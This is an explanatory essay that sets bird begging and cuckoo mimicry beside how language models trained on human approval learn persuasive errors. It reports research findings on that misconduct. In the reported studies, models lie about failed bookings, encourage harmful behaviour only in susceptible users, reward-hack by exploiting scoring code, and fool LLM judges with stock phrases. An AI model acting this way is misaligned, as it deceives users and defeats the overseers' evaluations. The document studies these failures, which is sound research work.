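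How far the result applies depends heavily on the time limit. At an ordinary reading speed, a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour, so nobody could read it properly in the three minutes allowed. Even before training, people were wrong more than 40% of the time on a question where guessing would give a 50% error rate. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, they were wrong more than half the time. Stiennon and colleagues' raters could read a whole Reddit post before judging a summary, and approval training did improve the results in that project. The programming test also differs from standard RLHF, because the researchers designed its reward to imitate a shortcut they had seen people take. The study is strong evidence that approval training can produce persuasive errors where people can't check the work. But it tested only two small models, now well out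 of date, so it is not much of a guide to how common such errors are in current products.

The researchers also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the approval-trained model's wrong programs. It did little better than chance, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The failure fits the idea that a model can make persuasive errors without anything like a hidden plan, but a probe can also fail for many other reasons.

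### Style in public votes

Public votes can reward style in the same way, and they also affect which models developers promote. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the site ranks the models by these votes. In 2024 its organisers estimated the effect of style by adding answer length and formatting to the statistical model behind the ranking. Length had the largest effect, and several models changed rank after the adjustment.

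In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, second on the site. The score belonged to an experimental version for conversation, not the version that people could download. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. When they added the downloadable version to the ranking, it came 32nd.

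Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported the same month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. If they differ in style, the developer will also tend to pick the style voters like best, even if it trained none of them on votes. This is selection in the biological sense, with the developer choosing which variant survives.

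Some visitors want a longer or friendlier answer, and a model that gives them one has not manipulated them. A model does manipulate a visitor when its style wins a vote that the visitor would have given to the other answer after checking both. A ranking cannot tell these cases apart because it records only the vote.

### What the cases have in common

In each case, the receiver cares about something that it cannot observe directly, and responds to something else that usually goes with it.

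| Receiver | What matters to it | What it responds to | What the signaller supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed warbler | How much food its own brood needs | Open mouths and calls | Calls at the rate of a whole brood |
| Red-flanked bluetail | How much food its own brood needs | Open mouths | Wing patches the colour of a mouth |
| Reader with three minutes | Whether the answer is right | A consistent argument with evidence | Consistent arguments, sometimes with invented evidence |
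| Student with ten minutes | Whether the program always works | A few simple tests | Programs that pass simple tests |
| Chatbot Arena voter | Which answer is better | Content, but also length and tone | Answers in a style that voters like |

The items in the second column are hard to fake, since one chick can't become four and better wording can't make a wrong answer right. Those in the third column are easier to fake, and the receiver has to respond before it can tell whether they are. A warbler has to feed its chick before seeing what it grows into, and a rater has to move on to the next answer.

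Fake signals can become more common in approval training than in nests. Each cuckoo needs a nest of its own, and most warblers in Britain never raise a cuckoo, so their response rule still benefits them. In approval training, a single policy writes every answer its users see, so training can change all of the answers at once.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that people approve 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Acting on an approved answer gains 1 point if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. For every 100 answers, people act on 40 right ones and 15 wrong ones, for a net gain of 10 points. Now suppose training raises approval of wrong answers to 48%, about the level in the programming task, without changing how people judge answers. They then act on 40 right answers and 24 wrong ones and lose 8 points overall, so they would do better to ignore the model.

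## Changing the evaluator: signals that alter the response rule

A young cuckoo gets extra food because its calls fit a rule that reed warblers already follow. Begging could also change the rule, so that parents later respond differently to the same display. This probably happens over many generations, because selection acts on begging and parents' responses together.

### How begging and feeding evolve together

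Suppose a parent brings a baseline amount of food *b* whatever its chick does, plus a further amount *a* for each unit of begging, so that a chick begging at level *x* gets *b* + *ax*. Kölliker, Ridenhour and Gaba (2010), in *Antagonistic Parent-Offspring Co-Adaptation*, modelled how selection acts on the baseline, *b*, and on the parent's sensitivity to begging, *a*. Harder begging brings a chick more food only if parents are sensitive to it. Selection can favour parents that give less, which they can do by lowering either *a* or *b*.

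For example, if the baseline *b* is 2 and the sensitivity *a* is 1, a chick that begs at level 2 gets 4 units of food. If chicks come to beg at level 4, they get 6. Parents could return to 4 units by halving their sensitivity, which would also halve the extra food a chick gets by begging harder. They could instead cut the baseline to zero, but each extra level of begging would still bring one more unit of food, and a silent chick would get nothing.

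Grodzinski and Johnstone, in *Parents and offspring in an evolutionary game*, asked how hard chicks should beg when parents supply less food. Biologists often expect them to beg harder, and most studies have found that they do, but in several studies well-fed chicks begged more than chicks in poor condition. Both results are possible in their model. When care is more demanding for parents, they supply less food, so each extra mouthful helps the chick more. But those parents also respond less to begging, so begging harder achieves less.

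Godfray's formulas show how the balance can change. The table takes the chick with *q* = 1 from the earlier example and changes only how much each unit of food reduces the parent's fitness.

| Parent's cost per unit of food | Food the chick gets | Extra food for each 0.01 of fitness spent on begging | Fitness the chick spends on begging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.53 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.08 | 1.83 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
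| 0.16 | 1.14 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

As food becomes scarcer, the chick first begs more and then less. How hard it begs depends on both its own need and its parents' response rule.

Bladon, Pascoal and colleagues (2023), in *The evolutionary demise of a social interaction*, tested what happens to begging when no parent responds to it. In some populations of burying beetles, whose larvae can feed themselves, they removed the parents before the eggs hatched in every generation. After 47 generations, larvae from these populations begged less than larvae from populations with parental care. Fathers from these populations left the nest sooner when the researchers let them stay, though mothers did not. Larvae from the populations without care had also evolved larger jaws and become more cooperative, so they may have begged less partly because they had better ways to feed.

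In birds, the evidence comes mostly from swapping whole clutches between nests. If begging and feeding have evolved together, chicks that beg hard should have generous biological parents, even when foster parents raise them. Estramil, Eens and Müller (2013), in *Coadaptation of Offspring Begging and Parental Provisioning*, found such a match in canaries. The match was clearer when they measured parents' generosity by how fast their foster chicks grew than by how often the parents fed them. Great tits also show a match, but house sparrows do not. *Divergent coevolutionary trajectories in parent–offspring interactions and discrimination against brood parasites* reports that researchers found a match in blue tits for fathers but not for mothers. Fresneau and Müller (2018), in *Flexible communication within bird families*, point out that a match could lie in how hard chicks beg on average or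 in how much their begging changes with hunger.

The match between parents and young may not be entirely genetic. Hinde, Johnstone and Kilner (2010), in *Parent-Offspring Conflict and Coadaptation*, argue that mothers pass information to their unborn chicks, for example through hormones. Here, though, the mother is the receiver, and she is adjusting the chicks that signal to her. The University of Cambridge's *Parents as agents of evolutionary change* reports that creating a mismatch between parents and young reduced the fitness of the young.

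There is little evidence that a chick changes its own parent's rule within one season. A parent that brings more food to a louder brood may be following the same rule throughout. To detect a change, researchers would have to show the same parents a standard display before and after a period of exaggerated begging, and none of these experiments did that. A chick also gains no food from its effect on how later generations of parents respond. A language model that gets feedback from the same person several times could, in principle, benefit from changing how that person judges its answers.

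### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct test of whether training on users' feedback produces manipulation. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the model and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model towards the answers with the best feedback and away from those with the worst, and repeated the process with the updated model.

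| Situation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist of a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the failure | Say that the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
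| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Only the situation involving advice on trying something harmful comes close to changing the evaluator, because the model's first answer affects what the user does next, which affects how the user rates the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because its users enjoy the harmful action. In the other situations, the model mostly found answers that satisfied a fixed rule.

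Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom gave good feedback for harmful encouragement. The background information hinted that these susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

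This targeting is hard to spot. If a model misbehaves only with 2% of users, someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most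 of the harmful examples, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The experiment shows that models can learn through training to find and target susceptible users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many real users are susceptible. Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results, though all the models are now old.

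Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. A product that remembers its users gives the model that information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that finished models agree most with users who seem closed to disagreement. This is a milder example of tailoring, though their study does not show that user feedback caused it.

### How easily people's judgements change

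A model can change an evaluator only if the evaluator's judgements can change. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold theirs. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, as raters do in RLHF, and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

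The result does not mean that 91% of preference data is wrong, because the participants had already made their choices and the explanation page did not show the other answer. Some also noticed more than they reported at the time, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. Failing to notice a swap is also different from changing one's mind. But Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped choice of face carried it over into later choices, and others in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

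Automated judges can change their judgments too. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred an answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But the typical model gave up its original choice about 91% of the time under explicit social pressure.

Experiments on personal advice come closer to showing how a model's answers could affect later judgements. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed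 this model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

| Experiment | People | Effect of support on feeling in the right | Effect of support on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
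| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are differences between the supportive and critical conditions on seven-point scales. Participants also rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the supportive model 8 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on people's judgements of the dispute were much the same whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

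The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of support from that of criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that criticism may matter a good deal for approval. Its participants' average satisfaction rating was 3.76 for an "objective" version of an assistant and 4.41 for the ordinary version. But they did not rate the ordinary version significantly differently from two sycophantic ones. Raters may therefore penalise bluntness without rewarding extra flattery.

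Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral condition and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic AI also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others.

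In this study, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. The rise was steeper than with the neutral AI. Since the AI could not have been getting to know them, the change probably happened in the people, which bears directly on whether an evaluator's rule can change. But the change was small, and people's ratings of the conversations' helpfulness did not rise.

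In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited its objective advice.

### What nobody has yet shown

People's judgements shift after they talk to an agreeable model, and training on simulated feedback can produce manipulation. But the studies with people used models that researchers had instructed how to behave, and the training study had no real users. Neither kind of study shows that a deployed model has learned through training to steer its raters over time.

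For that to happen, training would have to reward a model for the later benefit of changing someone now. Williams and colleagues tested for this by training over conversations of up to ten steps. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two steps, but the longer training was unstable, so this is only weak evidence that the incentive is harmless.

Developers are building methods that could provide the necessary feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to update a model from users' replies without asking for ratings. In one test, the updated model suited a user's preferences better than the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. The researchers set the user's preferences themselves, so the test could not show whether a model can change a user.

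Users' standards could also drift without any model benefiting from the change. If agreeable answers make people a little less tolerant of criticism, a reward model refitted to their ratings will make the next policy more agreeable, which may reduce its users' tolerance further. This would be more like the coevolution of begging and feeding than deliberate persuasion. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update describe how the model's behaviour changed, but include no measurements of whether its users' standards changed.

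Having people judge old answers again would show whether their standards had changed. A convincing study would also compare them with people who had used a different model and show that training had rewarded the behaviour that changed the first group's standards.

### Whose preferences should count?

If an AI can change what a person wants, it is unclear which of that person's preferences it should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging good habits. Alice might end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

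They compare eight ways to decide which preferences count, and find a problem with each.

| Rule for the AI | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Judge each moment by the person's preferences at that moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Judge everything by the person's final preferences | Objections the person had earlier no longer count, so there is even more reason to change them |
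| Judge everything by the person's initial preferences | The person may be held to views they would have outgrown |
| Use the preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help the person develop better ones, and may still influence them |
| Follow current preferences, but never alter how they would have developed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Consider only the next step | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
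| Choose one set of preferences as the correct one | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The choice of which preferences count matters a great deal for Bob, who becomes a believer when exposed to conspiracy theories. If his preferences at each moment count, the AI gains by converting him once it plans far enough ahead. If only his final preferences count, it gains by converting him even over a single step. Counting only his initial preferences would protect him, but if he were already a believer, the same rule would have the AI keep him one. Under the last rule in the table, the AI would have to leave him alone.

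Satisfying a person's initial preferences can also leave them with a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would dislike being one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Planning over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem either. It removes the incentive for influence that takes time to work, but it can leave long-term harm out of account. Clickbait gets more clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

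The mathematics alone also can't establish which kinds of influence are acceptable. The numbers in Bob's example could also describe someone who dislikes exercise until a coach persuades them to take it up, and most people would judge that change differently. Carroll and colleagues think there may be no definitive answer, but that AI systems could still make acceptable compromises, as people do when they help one another without a theory of changing preferences. A study that found a lasting change in how users judge answers would face the same difficulty, because a good tutor also changes a student's standards.

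## Judging by what the signaller cannot fake

A chick can stretch higher or call faster within seconds, but it cannot put on weight before its parent chooses whom to feed. A parent that cannot trust begging can therefore rely more on size. In the University of Oxford's *Quality of environment explains why some birds choose to neglect*, the biologist Shana Caro says parents attend to features like body size "because they can't be exaggerated".

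### Size and begging across species

In their survey of 143 bird species, Caro and colleagues converted each of 1,544 results from 306 studies into a correlation, such as the one between how hard chicks begged and how much food they got. They also rated feeding conditions as poor, normal or good for the population studied. The figures below are on a transformed scale, where 0 means no link and small values are close to ordinary correlations.

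| What parents respond to | Species | Average link with feeding | Change with each step towards better conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begging | 61 | 0.62 | +0.35 |
| Mouth colour and similar features | 15 | 0.36 | −0.71 |
| Body size | 120 | 0.43 | −0.14 |

The link with size was 0.50 in species whose broods commonly lose chicks and 0.19 in species that usually raise the whole brood. Parents favoured smaller chicks in only 2 of the 120 species.

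A chick's size is harder to fake than its begging, but it is a poor guide to hunger, because a large chick has often had more food already. Large chicks are also more likely to survive, so favouring them makes sense for a parent that can't raise the whole brood.

The survey could not establish that parents change their response rule when food is short. If every chick is starving and begs as hard as it can, begging will not predict which chick gets fed, even if the parents' rule has not changed. Caro and colleagues raised this possibility themselves.

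### An experiment with great tits

Caro, Velasco and colleagues tested the question on wild great tits in a Dutch forest (*Parental control*, 2025). For a week after the eggs hatched, they gave half the pairs about 20 g of mealworms and waxworms a day, roughly a fifth of what a brood needs. The other pairs got an empty tray. That week, 59% of the pairs given extra food lost no chicks, compared with 18% of the others.

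On the eighth day the researchers stopped the extra food and gave every pair a foster brood of six or seven unrelated chicks. They ranked the chicks in each home nest by weight and assigned them alternately to foster broods, so that every foster brood had a similar range of sizes. About half of each brood came from nests that had received extra food. Just before filming, the researchers hand-fed every other chick in order of weight until it was full, so that some large chicks and some small ones would beg very little.

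They then filmed the nests for four and a half hours and discarded the first half-hour. An observer who didn't know which parents had received extra food scored the posture of every chick at each feeding. The main analysis covered 29 broods, 54 parents, 199 chicks and 1,121 feeding visits.

In both groups, chicks that begged harder than their nestmates were more likely to get the food. Parents given extra food responded about equally to begging from chicks of any size, while the other parents responded less to begging from the smallest chick. The slopes below, derived from the published estimates, show how steeply a chick's odds of getting food rose with its begging. A slope of 0 would mean that begging made no difference.

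| | Smallest chick | Other chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Parents given extra food | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Parents given none | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The contrast between the two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.0034, against a strict threshold of 0.007), though the difference within the top row is not. Parents without extra food still responded to the smallest chick's begging, but only a little over half as strongly as to its nestmates' begging. The researchers had expected parents to switch more sharply from relying on begging to relying on size.

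Two parents' response rules can be compared only if both parents face similar broods, but in an ordinary nest a food shortage changes the chicks as well as the parents. Here, the foster broods of the two groups did not differ detectably in average begging, average weight or the spread of either, so the difference in feeding most likely came from the parents. This is also evidence against a pure scramble, in which similar broods should divide the food in similar ways whichever parent brings it.

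The experiment doesn't show what had changed in the parents. They may have adjusted to how much food they had been finding, but the pairs without extra food had also lost more chicks and may have been in worse condition themselves. The researchers measured the chicks' posture but not their calls, and tested chicks of only one age. They advise caution because their sample of 29 broods is small.

In the blue tit experiment in *Size matters but hunger prevails*, parents fed the chicks that had gone without food, whether they were the heaviest or the lightest in the brood. The lightest chicks generally begged for longer than the heaviest, about 3.9 seconds a visit compared with 2.6, but did not get more food.

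A preference for size would also lead a host to favour a young common cuckoo, which grows far larger than the host's own chicks. To avoid this, the host needs evidence of whose chick it is feeding.

### Recognising a cuckoo by its call

Birds can spot a foreign egg in two ways, according to Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution*. They can compare each egg with an internal template of their own eggs, or they can look for the odd one out. The second method doesn't work against a cuckoo chick that has emptied the nest, because there is nothing left to compare it with.

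Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, often recognise a cuckoo chick anyway. In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) found that the fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of nests containing a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick, and every nest containing a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which lays in fairy-wren nests only occasionally.

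*Embryonic Learning of Vocal Passwords in Superb Fairy-Wrens Reveals Intruder Cuckoo Nestlings* (Colombelli-Négrel et al., 2012) proposes an explanation based on the calls female fairy-wrens make to their eggs. After hatching, the chicks beg with a call that contains key elements of their own mother's. The researchers moved eggs between nests and found that the chicks' calls were most like those of the foster mother, less like those of the genetic mother, and least like those of cuckoo chicks. When they played recordings at nests, adults responded more to the calls of chicks hatched there than to those of other wrens or cuckoos.

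The researchers call the shared element a password. Cuckoo embryos have little time to learn it. Scientific American's *Wrens Teach Eggs to Sing* reports that wren embryos hear the calls for about five days before hatching, and cuckoo embryos for only about two.

The method is far from perfect, since the wrens in the earlier study kept feeding 60% of the Horsfield's cuckoos. Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues report in *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren* that females also make the opposite mistake. They sometimes abandon a single chick of their own, because a lone chick in the nest is one of the cues that prompt them to leave. Experienced females made fewer errors of both kinds. Females also abandoned single chicks more readily when more adult cuckoos were around.

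An invented example shows why it should matter how common cuckoos are. Suppose 5% of nests contain a lone wren chick for ordinary reasons, and every nest a cuckoo lays in ends up with a lone cuckoo chick. If cuckoos lay in 20% of nests, a lone chick has an 80% chance of being a cuckoo. If they lay in 1%, the chance is 17%, and a wren that abandoned every lone chick would usually be abandoning its own.

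Biologists also disagree about whether the mother's calls count as teaching. By a common definition, an animal teaches only if it loses something by doing so. The researchers had found that predators took more eggs from nests where females called more. Critics replied that losing eggs does not harm the mother immediately or personally. *Teaching behavior is responsive and costly in fairy-wrens* (2018) disputes this objection.

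It is also uncertain how much the password helps against cuckoos. *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* (Yong, 2012) reports that there were very few cuckoos at the 2012 study site. The calls may have other uses too. In *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures*, Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) recorded females of eight species in the same family, and all of them called in the nest. Earlier work on one of these species, the red-backed fairy-wren, had found that chicks that copied the call more accurately got more food.

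Unlike body size, a password is easy to produce once a chick knows it, so it works only until the cuckoo learns it. The parents' behaviour can reveal it. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks seem to try out different calls, and may gradually find the right one if closer matches bring more food. The chicks moved to thornbill nests perhaps learned this way.

A host that decides early leaves less time for this. Fan-tailed gerygones usually throw a cuckoo chick out within 24 hours of hatching, but chicks' begging calls take three or four days to develop a definite structure. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* therefore suggests that the gerygones judge the chick by its appearance.

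### Rewards from checkable outcomes

An evaluator of a language model can also rely less on the signal. If a problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's answer against it and ignore the presentation, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score. This avoids the difficulty in the Sidney game, where the rater could not tell good answers from bad ones.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way. DeepSeek used simple rules to check the model's final answers to mathematics problems against the correct ones, and ran its programs against tests. During training, the model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model at this stage because it had found that a model in training could learn to exploit one during large-scale training. Rewarding correctness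 also worked better than rewarding a stand-in for human judgement in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

An evaluator that relies on checkable results, like a parent that feeds by size, gets reliable evidence about only part of what it wants. The DeepSeek model trained only on rule-based rewards wrote out reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, because the rules rewarded little besides correct answers in the right format. For the version it released as a general assistant, DeepSeek went back to using a reward model of human preferences to score tasks such as writing, where no rule could check the result.

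Checking only the final answer can also reward luck. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and it gets the same reward for those answers as for ones it worked out. If "I don't know" gets zero reward, like a wrong answer, guessing earns more reward on average than admitting ignorance.

### Feedback after the consequences

Much of the advice people ask for can't be checked against a known right answer, but they may find out later whether it was any good. Ordinary feedback depends partly on the rater's prediction of how things will turn out, which the model's answer can influence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators what is likely to happen after a piece of advice before they rate it.

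Suppose a shopper asks whether a television has a certain feature and the product page doesn't say. An assistant that says yes gets 5 out of 5 on the spot, and one that admits it can't tell gets 3. Now suppose the shopper rates the bluff only after using the television, and gives it 5 if the feature is there and 1 if it isn't. If 30% of such televisions have the feature, the bluff averages

0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2,

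so admitting ignorance now scores better. But the bluff would win again if more than half of the televisions had the feature. Hindsight feedback rewards advice that tends to turn out well, which is not quite the same as honest advice.

Liang and colleagues compared the method with training on immediate feedback in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Models trained with hindsight served users' goals better in simulations and in evaluations with people. The method uses simulated outcomes because waiting for real ones would make training very slow. The researchers argue mathematically that it can help even when the simulated outcomes come from the model being trained.

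These were narrow tasks in which the user's goal was clear and the outcome soon showed whether they had reached it. Many consequences take longer to appear. Williams and colleagues' simulated users, for example, rated the model after enjoying something harmful but before the harm appeared. Waiting longer would not always help, because advice can change what the person wants, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice's diet.

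### Checks by tools and other models

An evaluator can also check an answer without waiting. One method is to split the answer into factual claims, search for evidence on each, and reward the policy for the share that the evidence supports. The evidence comes from outside the conversation, so the policy can't change it by sounding confident.

Chen and colleagues tried this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), and found that policies learned to game a reward based only on factual accuracy, some by writing less detailed answers and others by writing less relevant ones. An answer with 5 claims, all true, scores 100%, while a far more informative one with 36 true claims out of 40 scores 90%. The researchers then rewarded detail and relevance as well as accuracy. Across six tests, the resulting model's rate of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower on average, and its answers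 were 23% more detailed.

That is a large improvement, but part of the new reward still depends on a model judging from the text whether an answer is relevant. If a search tool returns pages that repeat a common mistake, the policy earns a reward for repeating it.

Asking a second model to judge the whole answer is simpler but offers less protection. The second model is given the same persuasive text as a human rater, and may have been trained on similar people's judgments. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested would often confirm a user's mistake if used this way.

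A judge can still be fooled when it is given the correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges whose only task was to decide whether an answer matched a reference. Some judges accepted responses that contained no answer, only a stock phrase used to introduce a solution. The researchers noticed this when a policy in training had stopped solving problems and was producing little besides such phrases.

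A young cuckoo does something similar when it calls like a whole brood, though the policy had even less to back up its signal. A simple program that compared two numbers would not have accepted the phrase. An evaluator is safer when the signaller has less influence over the check, and adding another judge doesn't necessarily reduce that influence.

### When the learner can influence the evidence

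A model that works as an agent, running programs and editing files, may be able to tamper with the tests that score it, whereas a chick cannot tamper with its parent's perception of its weight. The model can also write a program that passes the tests without doing the job.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happened. On one set of research engineering tasks, OpenAI's o3 model exploited a flaw in the scoring or the task in about 30% of runs. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, it did so in 0.7%. METR thought the difference was probably because the model could see all the scoring code in the first set. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove this.

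The wrens' password suggests keeping the test where the model cannot read or change it. This prevents direct tampering, but a hidden test still affects the policy if its result feeds into the reward. If a hidden suite does not detect one kind of error, programs with that error score as well as correct ones, and if they are also easier to write, training will make them more common. This can happen without the policy ever seeing the tests, just as a cuckoo chick can find a call that works without hearing it first.

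A developer can keep some tests out of training and use them only to measure the finished model. If the score on the training tests rises while the score on the held-out tests does not, the model has learned to do well on the training tests without getting better at the task. But the held-out tests become less useful each time the developer uses them to choose between versions, because picking the version with the best score favours whatever raises that score. This happened when developers submitted many variants to Chatbot Arena.

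## Changing what a signal earns

A parent that has to rely on begging can still change how it responds. It can respond less strongly, feed chicks that beg quietly, attack chicks that beg too often, or limit how many calls it answers. Developers of language models have similar options, as well as a few that birds don't have.

### Missing some calls

The economist Mark Whitmeyer has argued that some inattention can help the receiver in the Sidney game, and the earlier numbers can illustrate how. After counting its share of the parent's loss, a needy chick gains 0.7 from food and a healthy one 0.2. If calling reduces a chick's payoff by 0.1, both still gain by calling to a parent that feeds every caller.

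Now suppose the parent notices slightly fewer than half of all calls and feeds the chick whenever it notices one. A healthy chick's expected gain falls just below the cost of the call, so it stays silent. A needy chick still expects to gain about 0.35, so it calls. If one chick in ten is needy, the parent is about 0.005 better off on average than if no chick ever called. At the hybrid equilibrium described earlier, with the same cost of calling, the parent was 0.025 worse off.

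The parent feeds about half of callers both at the hybrid equilibrium and when it is inattentive. But at the hybrid equilibrium it hears every call, so if healthy chicks stopped calling, it would start feeding every caller, and the healthy chicks would soon call again. An inattentive parent can't feed every caller because it misses some calls, so its chicks stay honest. The inattention therefore has to come from something the parent can't switch off, such as poor hearing or short visits, and needy chicks often go unfed as a result.

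If a developer threw away a random half of raters' approvals, this would halve the incentive for both right and wrong answers, because approval earns a policy the same reward for either.

### Responding less than the evidence warrants

A receiver can also respond to every signal, but more weakly than the evidence seems to justify. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this for receivers such as search engines, whose rankings give website owners a reason to manipulate the data the engine uses. The more weight the engine puts on a signal, the more owners manipulate it, and some owners are better at this than others.

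In a simple case, let *q* be a site's true quality and *g* its owner's gaming ability. The two are independent, each has a variance of 1, and all quantities are measured from their averages. The engine multiplies the signal by a weight β (here not the penalty in RLHF) to get its estimate of quality. Owners respond to that weight, so the signal is *q* + β*g* and the estimate is β(*q* + β*g*). The expected squared error is

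(1 − β)² + β⁴.

Frankel and Kartik split this error into two parts. One is the error that would remain even if the engine made the best linear estimate from its signals. The other comes from giving those signals a different weight than they justify.

| Weight β | Error from manipulated signals | Error from using the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the signal) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
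| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (trust the signal fully) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An engine that set its weight using data from before any manipulation would choose 1. Owners would then start gaming, and the new data would support a weight of only 0.5. At 0.5 they would game less, so the next batch of data would support 0.8. If the engine keeps updating, the weight settles at 0.68, which fits the data collected while that weight is in use.

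The best weight is 0.59, lower than 0.68. Because the second kind of error is at its minimum at 0.68, lowering the weight slightly from there adds almost nothing to it but reduces the first kind straight away. At 0.59, the total error is about 9% lower than at 0.68.

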